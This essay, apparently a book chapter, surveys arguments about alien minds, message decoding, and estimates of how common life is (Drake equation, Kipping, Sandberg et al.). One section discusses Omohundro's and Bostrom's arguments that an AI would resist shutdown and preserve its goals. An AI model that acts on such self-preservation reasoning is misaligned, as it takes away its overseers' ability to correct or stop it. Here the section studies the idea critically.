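The book with Minsky's essay also had a chapter by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who thought that alien science would probably be unlike ours. Rescher (2020) gives his reasons in *The Realm of Facts*. He accepts that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, but holds that a science also depends on the senses, needs and interests of whoever develops it. People took up astronomy because they have eyes, live on the surface of their planet and need to know the seasons to grow food. Intelligent porpoises might develop an excellent theory of moving water but none of crystals, and mole-like creatures might never think of optics.

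It follows, according to Rescher, that alien science need not be an earlier or later stage of ours. Nobody can say whether Chinese cookery is more advanced than Roman cookery, because the cooks were not trying to make the same thing. He estimates that ten million civilisations have some kind of science. He then supposes that 1 in 1,000 of these uses its science to guide its technology, and that in 1 in 10,000 of those the technology has aims close enough to ours for a comparison. That leaves

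10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,

which may be us. But Rescher takes the first fraction from "terrestrial experience" and more or less guesses the second. If both were 1 in 10, there would be 100,000 such civilisations. The calculation expresses his opinion without adding much support for it.

Rescher's argument from the senses is also weaker than it looks. Humans cannot sense X-rays or radio waves, but they have detailed theories of both because they can study them with instruments. Intelligent moles could discover light in the same way. Limits set by needs and interests are harder to overcome, because someone has to want an instrument before anyone builds it.

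*Counting on Beauty* (2008) replies instead that we need only anticipate aliens similar enough to us to build radio or laser transmitters. This makes good use of a selection effect, because anyone we find by radio must be able to handle frequency, power and timing. However, they might be able to do so without having a theory of them. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* compares alien technology with sword-making, which smiths mastered long before anyone could explain the chemistry of steel.

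Even aliens who had the same theory might express it in a form we wouldn't recognise. Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, points out that physicists themselves have disagreed about which quantities are basic. In Newton's theory, an object at distance *r* from a mass *M* accelerates towards it at

*a* = *GM*/*r*².

Astronomers can choose units in which the constant *G* equals 1. Then *M* = *ar*², where *a* is the gravitational acceleration at distance *r* from the mass, and mass needs no unit of its own, such as the kilogram. In this system the Earth's mass is about 4 × 10¹⁴ cubic metres per second squared.

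Swartz's other example supports him less well. In the 1920s physicists developed two versions of quantum mechanics with very different mathematics, and he suggests that a civilisation with only one of them would not understand the other. But in 1926, the year he published his own version, Erwin Schrödinger argued that the two were equivalent. Physicists could translate between them quickly because they knew both kinds of mathematics. A civilisation that knew only one would take longer, but it could still find the translation.

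### Messages for strangers

In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language that recipients were supposed to be able to learn from the message alone. It begins with numbers, sent as groups of pulses. A new signal appears between two groups of three pulses, then between two groups of five, until the receiver works out that it means "equals". Addition, variables and logic follow in the same way. Lincos then moves on to behaviour. One character sets another a mathematical problem, hears the answer and responds with a word for "good" or "bad", depending on whether the answer is right.

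The receiver can learn the arithmetic just by noticing patterns. The conversations require much more, because the receiver has to think of separate individuals who question and judge one another. Minsky suspected that even Freudenthal's social lessons would work, but he had only his intuition to support this.

Other messages use pictures. In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico transmitted 1,679 binary digits. Since 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73, the digits fill a rectangle only if it is 23 or 73 columns wide. At a width of 23, they form a picture that includes a human figure. The factors don't depend on who receives the message, but the picture is useful only to beings who can interpret pictures. In *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the American cryptologist Lambros Callimahos simply assumed that all higher forms of life have sight or an equivalent.

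People have tried such messages on one another. After a SETI conference at Green Bank in 1961, Frank Drake sent the nine other participants a string of digits that formed a picture. According to Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, only Bernard Oliver replied, with digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. He had evidently realised that Drake's message was a picture. About a year later, an engineer decoded the message after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code-breakers.

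Busch and Reddick (2009), in *Testing SETI Message Designs*, tested a message written in an artificial language, without pictures. Michael Busch wrote it and Rachel Reddick decoded it in about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper. She noticed that two strings were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often, and guessed that they were opening and closing brackets. A symbol between identical strings had to mean "equals". Five undergraduates also tried to decode the message, for no more than an hour each. Three identified the brackets, and two of those also worked out the symbols for "equals", "does not equal" and whole numbers.

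Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest, and she had help that an alien would lack. She recognised the formula for water and already knew what the Sun is made of. The published decoding also gives the constant *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. A reader who knows *e* can easily correct this mistake, but a stranger might puzzle over it for a long time.

Heller ran a much larger test in 2016. He posted nearly two million digits online and received 66 correct solutions in less than six weeks, about half of them from people who had used hints in public discussions. Nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. He also posted six questions, including one about the aliens' height, so people knew to look for a body.

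In the art project "A Sign in Space", a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a message to Earth in May 2023. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the raw radio signal. In June 2024, a father and daughter in the United States showed that it contained a picture of five amino acids. Nobody has settled what the picture means. The artist, Daniela de Paulis, says in Green Bank Observatory's *When Aliens Call, Who Will Answer the Phone* that she wanted to challenge anthropocentrism and encourage several interpretations, so the lack of agreement partly reflects her design. The picture was also a diagram of molecules, which people recognise because they have seen similar ones in chemistry books.

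Successes in these trials are weak evidence that aliens would understand us, because sender and receiver shared a planet, a kind of body and usually a scientific education. Failures are more informative. If the sender's own colleagues can't decode a message, it probably relies on knowledge or habits that even they don't share, and strangers are likely to do worse. But people may also fail because they don't try hard enough. Drake's colleagues were busy and the undergraduates had an hour, while a civilisation that received a real message might study it for centuries.

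Extraterrestrials may need more than time to decipher a human message. Scholars puzzled over Egyptian hieroglyphs for centuries and made little progress until they had the Rosetta Stone, which gave the same text in Greek. The Egyptians had not written for strangers, but the scholars were also human and knew a good deal about Egyptian history. Atri, DeMarines and Haqq-Misra (2011), in *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, therefore propose a website where people from different cultures could try to read one another's messages. Such tests could show which parts of a message depend on a particular culture, but they could not reveal assumptions that all humans share, because every reader would be human.

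### Means that suit almost any goal

Goals vary widely even among humans, so an alien's may be very hard to predict. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted means instead. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, unless its makers had designed it very carefully, because it could not win games while it was off.

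In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the idea that certain means are useful for so many different goals that intelligent agents will probably pursue them, whatever else they want. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom was writing about artificial intelligence, but the reasoning would apply to any agent that plans.

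The argument relies mainly on the general premise that achieving things usually takes time and resources, and it does not require the robot to fear death as humans do. But it also assumes a single planner with lasting goals, and humans are the best-known example of that. Evolution does not always produce creatures that put their own survival first. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and a worker honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal.

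In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis by imagining a rational agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and prefer choices that give it more options later. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

Keeping choices open can help an agent get the outcome it prefers. Suppose one action leads to a fixed outcome, and another lets the agent choose later among three others. If the agent's preferences among the four outcomes are random, its favourite will be among those three 75% of the time. But such a tendency may not predict much. If an agent has 100 options and is three times as likely to take one of them as any other, its chance of taking that one is 3/102, or about 3%.

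Defenders of the thesis can reply that real goals are not random. A randomly chosen desire is as likely to favour a world in which the agent has few resources as one in which it has many, whereas an agent that wants as much as possible of something, whether offspring or paperclips, will nearly always find resources useful. This is a good reply, but it narrows the thesis from almost any goal to the goals that evolution or designers tend to produce. People have very few examples of minds from which to learn what those goals are.

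Another objection concerns the wish to keep one's goals. In 2025 Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. Defenders can answer that an agent that plans ahead will foresee the change and try to prevent it while it still has the goal. That seems right for an agent that looks far enough ahead, but not every agent does.

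In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks it may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost total power.

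### The values of agents nobody can contact

Caspar Oesterheld (2017) needed to predict what unobserved agents would want as well as how they would pursue it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that players who reason exactly alike will make the same choice, so each should cooperate. Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason like us. He argues that if we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account, even though no signal can ever pass between us.

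People often fail to reason alike, even when they know one another. In 1983 Hofstadter invited 20 friends to play a version of the game by post, and 14 of them chose to betray the others. Oesterheld's argument requires only that some distant agents accept it, but we still have to know what they value to help them. He uses human moral psychology and evolution as evidence of their values. Since we can affect only events near us, we need to know what these agents want to happen far away from them. He is therefore interested in how people think about distant things.

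Natural selection gives some reason to expect familiar values. Where individuals meet repeatedly and can remember who helped them, those who return favours often do better than those who never return them. This reasoning does not depend on human history, though it applies only to beings who live this way.

Other values depend on how a species reproduces. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined humans raised under the same conditions as hive bees. He thought unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Humans look after a few helpless children for many years, but a cod lays millions of eggs and leaves them. An intelligent species descended from something like a cod might not see the young as especially precious.

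Human values are therefore a poor sample of the values of all evolved beings. People inherited their emotions from the same ancestors, so eight billion people are not eight billion independent observations. If humanity counts as one observation, the calculation used earlier for a person's own opinion gives an expected 2/3 of species sharing a given human value. This assumes that humans are a randomly chosen species. Values that differ between human cultures, such as how much of a windfall to offer a stranger, are an even less reliable guide.

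Oesterheld considers only agents who accept his reasoning. These agents may be more like us in some ways, such as being interested in abstract arguments. But the restriction also shrinks the human sample to the few people who find the idea convincing, and they are not representative of humanity. Agents can also make decisions in the same way without sharing values, just as two chess players can reason identically while wanting opposite results. Some of his practical advice, such as encouraging moral reflection and respect for different values, depends less on getting the details right.

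### Whether old civilisations must be kind

Many SETI researchers have expected old civilisations to be altruistic. The usual argument is that a warlike civilisation with powerful weapons would destroy itself, so those that last must have given up war. The science writer Keith Cooper objects in *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020) that a species could be at peace with itself and still hate outsiders, or could keep the peace through a dictatorship.

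Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all young civilisations are warlike among themselves, and that 10% of these survive for a million years, compared with 50% of the peaceful ones. Peaceful civilisations will then make up 83% of the survivors. But if 20% of each group are kind to aliens, 20% of the survivors will be too. Survival selects for kindness to aliens only if it is correlated with peace at home. Peace at home and kindness to outsiders may be correlated in humans, though a country can be peaceful at home while fighting wars abroad.

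Biologists' usual explanations of altruism give little reason to expect aliens to help us. Animals help relatives because they share genes, but aliens would not be our relatives. Animals also help others who may return the favour, but a civilisation 500 light years away would wait at least 1,000 years for an answer. Cooper thinks SETI researchers who expect generous aliens look for powerful, continuous beacons and may miss cheaper signals that appear only briefly.

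The opposite prediction is no more reliable. Paul Gilster, interviewing Cooper, quotes James Trefil and Michael Summers, who infer from natural selection and human history that aliens will probably be no more peaceful than we are. Cooper replies that humans are a sample of one and that a harsh planet might favour species that cooperate.

### Intelligence we might not recognise

Some writers conclude that aliens may be so different from us that we would not recognize them as intelligent. In *Solaris* (1961), a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a living ocean covers a planet. Generations of scientists fill libraries with descriptions of the vast shapes it forms, without learning what any of them are for. When one group bombards the ocean with X-rays, it presents each of them with a living copy of someone from their memories. They never find out whether this is a gift, an experiment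 or a reflex.

Lem's scientists have reason to suspect that the ocean is intelligent, because it stabilizes the planet's otherwise unstable orbit. Minsky defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and the ocean seems to qualify. The novel is therefore about a mind that people can detect but not understand. Scientists could test how well they understood such a mind by trying to predict what it would do next.

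Werth (1998) goes further in *The Anthropocentric Predicament and the Search for Extra‐terrestrial Intelligence*, holding that we will not recognise alien intelligence at all unless evolution on another planet repeats the history of the Earth. A clear message from beings with a different history would refute this claim, but finding nothing would not confirm it, because there may be nobody to find. Swartz likewise accepts that a successful search would prove his opponents right about alien science, but that an unsuccessful one would not prove him right.

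In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) suggest that aliens might see us as we see fish, and might not recognize our cities or our mathematics as the work of intelligent beings. They are right that being more intelligent than humans does not guarantee an understanding of humans. But they infer that such aliens would never harm us on purpose, then admit that the aliens might destroy all life as a precaution. If we know as little about these minds as Szocik and Abylkasymova say, neither prediction has much support.

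The more modest claim that *some* intelligence somewhere is unrecognisable could well be true, but no observation could refute it, since even a hundred recognisable civilisations would not rule out an unrecognisable one. Nobody could confirm it with an example either, because they would have to recognise the example first. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, avoids this problem by counting even swirling natural patterns as intelligent, but the word then no longer distinguishes a civilisation from the weather. He argues that the computation in such patterns is as sophisticated as anything on Earth. Minsky replied to a similar suggestion about storms and stones that it makes no sense to call something intelligent if nobody can say how it resembles what we already call intelligent.

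It is easier to test the narrower claim that people can overlook a signal until they find the right way to study it. This has happened on Earth. Beekeepers had watched honeybees for centuries before the Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch worked out in the 1940s that a returning bee uses a dance to tell the others the direction and distance of food. He placed dishes of sugar water at known distances, compared the dances, and checked where the other bees went.

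## How common life and intelligence are: probabilities from one case

Predictions about what distant minds know or want matter only if such minds exist. Many people are sure they do because there are so many places for them to live. *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?* (Cowie, 2025) quotes two British astronauts who reason this way. Helen Sharman argues that there must be all sorts of life because there are billions of stars, and Tim Peake thinks the universe is "teeming with life".

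The expected number of planets with life is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chance that life arises on each. Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets. If the chance is one in a million, about 100,000 of them have life. If it is one in 10²⁰, only about one such galaxy in a billion has any life, and ours would have to be one of those. Astronomers have learned a great deal about the number of planets since 1995, but nobody knows the chance that life arises on a suitable one, so the expected number with life is still unknown.

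### Marbles, shoelaces and spaghetti

In *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1993), the philosopher Roy Mash criticised arguments for extraterrestrial intelligence. He found that people who make them nearly always appeal openly to large numbers, and often covertly generalise from a single instance. He thought the dispute came down to conflicting intuitions, and that nobody yet knew enough to resolve it.

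Cowie defends Mash and makes the hidden generalisation explicit. Someone who draws one red marble from a bag has some reason to think red marbles are common. Similarly, if the Earth is a planet drawn from a bag of planets, planets with life should be common. But the Earth also has shoelaces, and nobody infers that shoelaces are common in the galaxy. The argument therefore needs a reason to generalise about life in particular, just as Norton needed facts about elements to generalise from one sample of bismuth.

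The Earth is also not a random draw, because nobody could have found themselves on a planet without observers. Cowie compares the Earth to a marble that turns red when touched. Drawing a red marble would be no evidence about the color of the other marbles in the bag.

Since Mash wrote, scientists have found thousands of planets, oceans under the ice of several moons, and amino acids in a comet. Cowie accepts that a huge number of places probably have water and the main elements of life, but having these ingredients does not make life likely.

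Some estimates put the chance of assembling even the simplest organism at random at one in 10 to the power of several hundred, or thousands. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, 100 billion attempts would almost certainly fail. These estimates show how small the chance could be, but they are no better founded than the astronauts' optimism, because chemists look for a pathway of many smaller steps, which could make life far more likely. To measure the chance, scientists would have to count living planets in a fair sample or work out the pathway, and so far they can do neither.

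### What our own existence shows

One way of reasoning makes our existence much stronger evidence that observers are common. An observer called Alice, defined by her exact memories, might conclude that she probably lives in a universe with many observers, because such a universe is more likely to include someone with those memories than a universe with few.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give an example in which Alice begins by treating every power of ten as equally likely for the fraction of suitable sites where life arises. She ends up 99.9% sure that this fraction is more than one in 1,000, a conclusion she could reach without ever seeing the sky.

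Brewer and colleagues reject this result. They add the condition that Alice is a random pick from all observers. If there are *M* observers, each with a tiny chance ε of having Alice's memories, the chance that she exists is about *M*ε, and the chance of picking her is 1/*M*. The product is

*M*ε × 1/*M* = ε,

which is the same however many observers there are, as long as there is at least one. Alice learns only that the universe is not entirely without observers. If it has *N* suitable sites and each has a chance *p* of producing observers, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is small only when *p* is well below 1/*N*. With 10²⁰ sites, her existence fits any *p* from about 10⁻²⁰ to 1.

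The choice between the two rules depends on how people should count themselves among observers, and astronomical observations can't settle that. Brewer and colleagues' rule at least doesn't allow a person shut in a cell to prove that the galaxy is full of life without observing anything outside it.

Under their rule, where we live is more informative. Red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, are much more common than Sun-like stars, yet we orbit a Sun-like one. If 99% of observers in these two kinds of system lived around red dwarfs, our chance of living around a Sun-like star would be 1%, compared with 50% if half of them did. This is some evidence against Sagan's view that small stars are good places to expect intelligence. But it concerns individuals rather than civilisations, as Brewer and colleagues point out, so it may only mean that civilisations around Sun-like stars have larger populations.

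### What scientists believe

Between February and June 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked scientists whether they agreed that life, complex life and intelligent life are each likely to exist elsewhere in the universe (*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*).

| Extraterrestrial life that is likely to exist | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind | 521 astrobiologists | 86.6% |
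| Life of at least a basic kind | 534 other scientists | 88.4% |
| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria | Astrobiologists | 67.4% |
| Organisms at least as intelligent as humans | Astrobiologists | 58.2% |

Fewer than 2% of the astrobiologists disagreed about basic life, and 10.2% disagreed about intelligent life. Most of the rest chose "neutral". Physicists and biologists gave similar answers, although people often say that physicists are more optimistic.

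These experts all know of the same single living planet, so surveying more of them doesn't extend the evidence beyond Earth. Scientists in other fields gave similar answers, which Vickers and colleagues take as a sign that astrobiologists' belief in alien life isn't merely the result of believers entering the field. That is reasonable, but the similarity may also mean that expertise in astrobiology makes little difference to this question.

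The survey acknowledges the problem. Using the climate panel's grid, which Vickers had also recommended for claims of detection, it concludes that the evidence justifies only moderate confidence. One reviewer objected that even this was too much, because there was effectively no evidence. The researchers replied that indirect evidence counts, and cited another expert opinion, a score of 7 out of 10 that four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology gave the evidence after discussing it for about 20 minutes.

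In *Do aliens exist?*, Vickers goes further and uses the argument from large numbers himself. If there are 100 billion billion habitable worlds and life has a one in a billion billion chance of arising on each, about 100 of them have life. He concludes that only the most radical pessimists should disagree with the statement about basic life. But chemistry doesn't set a lower limit of one in a billion billion on that chance. If the chance is one in 10³⁰, the expected number of worlds with life is 10⁻¹⁰.

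His example also shows that the scientists agreed to a very weak claim. A hundred living worlds among more than 100 billion galaxies is fewer than one per billion galaxies, so someone could agree with the statement and still expect every search for life to fail.

Vickers suggests also reporting the result without the neutral votes, which raises agreement to 97.8%. He argues that "neutral" is the safe and easy answer, since it can't be wrong. But it is also the accurate answer for a scientist who thinks nobody can estimate the chance of life arising, and removing the neutral votes leaves out the people who agree with Mash.

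### Life's early start

Life appeared early in Earth's history, which may be evidence that it starts easily. Cowie compares this to a lottery with a draw every week and an unknown number of entrants. Someone who wins in the first week has reason to think that few people entered.

In 2002 Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used life's early start on Earth to argue, with 95% confidence, that the chance of life arising on a planet like ours is above 13%. Brewer replied in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that the early start is some evidence that life is common, but does not rule out that life began only once in the universe.

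One complication is that observers take time to evolve. If that usually takes billions of years, they will find themselves only on planets where life began early, however rarely that happens. Cowie imagines a surveyor who asks everyone on Millionaire's Row whether they have won the lottery and concludes that it is easy to win.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much the early start is worth once this selection effect is included. Let life arise at a constant rate λ, measured in origins per billion years. The chance that it has not arisen after a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), so the chance that it has is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Observers exist only if life arose before some deadline *t*₂, and on Earth it had arisen by an earlier time *t*₁. Both times start when the planet became habitable. Among planets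 that met the deadline, the share where life had arisen by *t*₁ is

(1 − e^(−λ*t*₁)) / (1 − e^(−λ*t*₂)).

This is the likelihood, the chance of seeing such an early start if the rate is λ. The table gives its value when *t*₁ is 0.3 billion years and *t*₂ is 3 billion.

| Origins per billion years (λ) | Chance of a start this early |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
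| 10⁻²⁰ | 10% |

When λ is very large, the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to 1, so the fraction is too. When λ is tiny, 1 − e^(−λ*t*) is approximately λ*t*, so λ cancels and leaves *t*₁/*t*₂. If life is so unlikely that it arises only once before the deadline, it is about equally likely to arise at any time in that period, so the chance that it arises in the first tenth is about a tenth.

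An early start therefore favours fast life over slow life by at most *t*₂/*t*₁, which is 10 to 1 here, whatever the prior. The conclusion still depends on the prior. Someone who thought fast and slow life equally likely should move to 91% for fast life, while someone who gave fast life one chance in 1,000 should move only to about 1%. The last two rows also show that we cannot use an early start to tell a rare event from an almost impossible one.

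The times are uncertain too. If life took 0.2 billion years to start and had 3 billion years in which to do so, Spiegel and Turner get a factor of 15. If observers need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, the deadline for life to start is much earlier. With a cautious date for the first life, the two times become 0.8 and 0.9 billion years. The factor is then only 1.1, so the early start is very weak evidence.

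### Three ways of knowing nothing

Treating all possibilities as equally likely is still a choice of prior, because the result depends on how one lists them. Spiegel and Turner considered rates between 0.001 and 1,000 origins of life per billion years. If every rate in that range is equally likely, there is a 99.9% chance that the rate is above one, but if every average waiting time is equally likely, there is a 99.9% chance that the rate is below one. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, and life's early start on Earth barely changes either of them.

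According to Spiegel and Turner, Lineweaver and Davis got their result mostly from a choice of this kind. They had in effect treated every probability of life arising within a billion years, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. That assumption alone gives an 87% chance that the probability is above 13%.

Spiegel and Turner prefer to treat every power of ten in the rate of life's origin as equally likely. With their more optimistic dates, this gives a 12% chance that the rate is below one origin per billion years. But that figure depends on the lower limit they set for the rate. If the limit were 10⁻²² instead of 0.001, very low rates would be far more probable.

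A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence, because our existence requires only one. If life also had half a billion years to arise on Mars, a rate of 10⁻⁹ would give it about a one in 2 billion chance of doing so. Finding Martian life unrelated to ours would therefore practically rule out that rate. According to Scientific American, even this would not reveal how life begins. A planet's chance might be the sum of tiny chances in countless ponds and pores, or life might need cycles that involve the whole planet.

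Cowie argues that life could start easily even though no second origin has turned up on Earth in about four billion years, because existing organisms may already occupy the places that new life would need.

### How the odds rose from 3 to 13

Cowie also objects to the deadline. Anyone who sets it by assuming that observers typically take about four billion years to evolve is generalising from the Earth, as the optimists do. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoids this assumption. He treats the evolution of observers as a second random process, with its own unknown rate, which can begin only after life exists. Life and observers must both arise within the period *T* in which the Earth can support observers. Kipping puts *T* at 5.3 billion years, of which 4.4 billion have passed.

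Suppose both processes are so slow that each succeeds only by luck. On planets where both do succeed in time, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than *T* is then equally likely. An early origin of life leaves more room for the second wait, so early origins are more common on these planets. The chance that life began within a short time *t* is about 2*t*/*T*, twice what it would be if observers needed no time to evolve. If life starts fast, the chance is nearly 1. The odds in favour of fast life are therefore

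1 / (2*t*/*T*) = *T* / 2*t*.

This is a minimum. If observers usually evolve faster, the selection effect is weaker and the odds are higher.

In 2020 Kipping used two dates for the earliest evidence of life. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) kept the formula but added an older date, which was other researchers' estimate of when the last common ancestor of all known life lived. Those researchers compared genes that had duplicated before that ancestor's time and used fossils to calibrate the rate of change.

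| Evidence | Age (billion years) | Time after the first oceans (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in an ancient zircon crystal (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

By convention, statisticians call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, and the new date raised the result above that threshold. Kipping shows that the odds stay above 10 to 1 even if the Earth remains habitable for much longer or shorter than expected. They are more sensitive to the age of the common ancestor, which has a 95% range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion years. At 4.09 billion years, the formula gives odds of only 8.4 to 1. If life began on Mars and travelled here, Kipping's minimum odds are 9 to 1. Kipping also warns that the new date may not survive scrutiny.

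Evidence favouring a fast start to life by 13 to 1 gives a 93% probability only if someone began with even odds. In his 2020 paper, Kipping defends even odds because a fair prior should favour neither optimists nor pessimists. That is a sensible convention, but it isn't based on knowledge of chemistry. Brewer and colleagues, who show that the formulas from 2008 and 2020 are compatible, still conclude in 2026 that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities.

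Kipping's result also concerns what would happen if the Earth's history started again, and both papers warn that the Earth's conditions may be very rare. *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023) cites the 2020 result and then assumes that life originates once per billion years on each suitable planet near the Sun. It calls this rate a hypothesis, but a reader who sees only the resulting number of planets with life could mistake that number for a finding.

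The evidence is weaker for intelligence. Kipping finds odds of 3 to 2 that intelligent observers would rarely evolve if Earth's history were repeated. Humans appeared late in the habitable period, as one would expect if intelligence usually takes longer to evolve than the time available, but a single late arrival can't support much stronger odds.

### The Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" With so many stars, even a modest chance of intelligence around each should have produced many civilisations, so it seemed strange that nobody had seen any sign of one. People call this the Fermi paradox.

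Drake's equation, from 1961, splits the problem into seven factors. The number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect is

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*_c × *L*.

The factors are:

- *R*, the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year;
- *f*ₚ, the fraction of stars with planets;
- *n*ₑ, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars;
- *f*ₗ, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises;
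- *f*ᵢ, the fraction of those where intelligence evolves;
- *f*_c, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable;
- *L*, the number of years for which they stay detectable.

Tarter called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". It makes people state their assumption about each step, so others can dispute it. But the answer combines careful measurements of stars with guesses about life, so it is only as good as the guesses. Published values of *N* range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

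Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations with technology not far beyond ours. He excludes the possibility that we are alone because that would make us extraordinary, contrary to the mediocrity principle. He takes a figure roughly midway, in powers of ten, between one civilisation and 10 billion, and gets about 100,000. He admits that this is somewhat arbitrary. It is also circular as evidence that other civilisations exist, since he assumed from the start that they do.

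### An average of a hundred and an empty galaxy

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. To illustrate, they invent an example in which the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2.

Each of the nine factors averages 0.1, and multiplying these averages gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would therefore have 100 civilisations on average. If the chance per star really were one in a billion, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so finding nobody would be astonishing.

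But the one-in-a-billion chance in this example is uncertain. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases. The average was still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies offset many nearly empty ones.

Two cases show why. If all nine factors are 0.15, the galaxy has about 3,800 civilisations. If all nine are 0.05, as far below the average value as 0.15 is above it, the expected number is 0.2, and the galaxy is probably empty. The average of these two results is about 1,900, which describes neither galaxy. An average can be a good estimate of the number of civilisations per galaxy over many possible galaxies and still be a poor guide to whether anyone else lives in this one.

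Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation in two ways. In the first, they picked a value for each factor at random from published estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. In the second, they chose their own range for each factor.

| Result | Published estimates | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilisations in the galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
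| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

If there was always a fair chance that nobody else was there, the silence needs no special explanation, such as every civilisation destroying itself or choosing to hide. Taking the silence into account raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%. The lower figure is based on finding nothing around 1,000 stars. The higher one is based on nobody having settled our part of the galaxy, and it assumes that civilisations able to spread would do so.

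Sandberg and colleagues find little support for reading the silence as a warning that technological civilisations soon die out. The silence is evidence that at least one factor in the Drake equation is low, and it lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor most. In their calculation, it divides the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by between 7 and 10³⁷, but divides the median estimate of how long civilisations last by no more than about two.

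### Where the ranges come from

One objection is that these ranges are guesses too. Published estimates are not independent measurements, because their authors all know of only one inhabited planet and have often read one another's work. Some authors include a requirement such as a stable climate in the number of habitable planets, while others include it in the chance of life arising, so combining their estimates at random can count the same requirement twice or leave it out.

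Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges involve judgement, and the range for the origin of life is by far the widest. They note that life might need a thin film on a hot rock rather than a whole ocean, and unusually high concentrations of certain molecules. Each requirement could lower the rate at which life arises by a factor of 10¹⁰ or more. They also compare the origin of life to a protein finding its folded shape by random search, which could take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to. Before evolution began, some other process would have had to provide a shortcut, and nobody knows whether one did.

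They therefore describe the number of origins per habitable planet by a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This curve gives a 34% chance that the number is below 10⁻²⁰. With a standard deviation of 5 instead, the chance would be 0.003%. Their main result comes largely from the width of this one range, and it holds when the other ranges change. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, they find a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

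The objection is correct, but it doesn't restore the paradox. Someone who chooses a single probability for the origin of life is also guessing, while claiming to know the answer exactly. To confidently expect a crowded galaxy, they would have to explain why that probability can't be extremely small, which nobody has yet been able to do.

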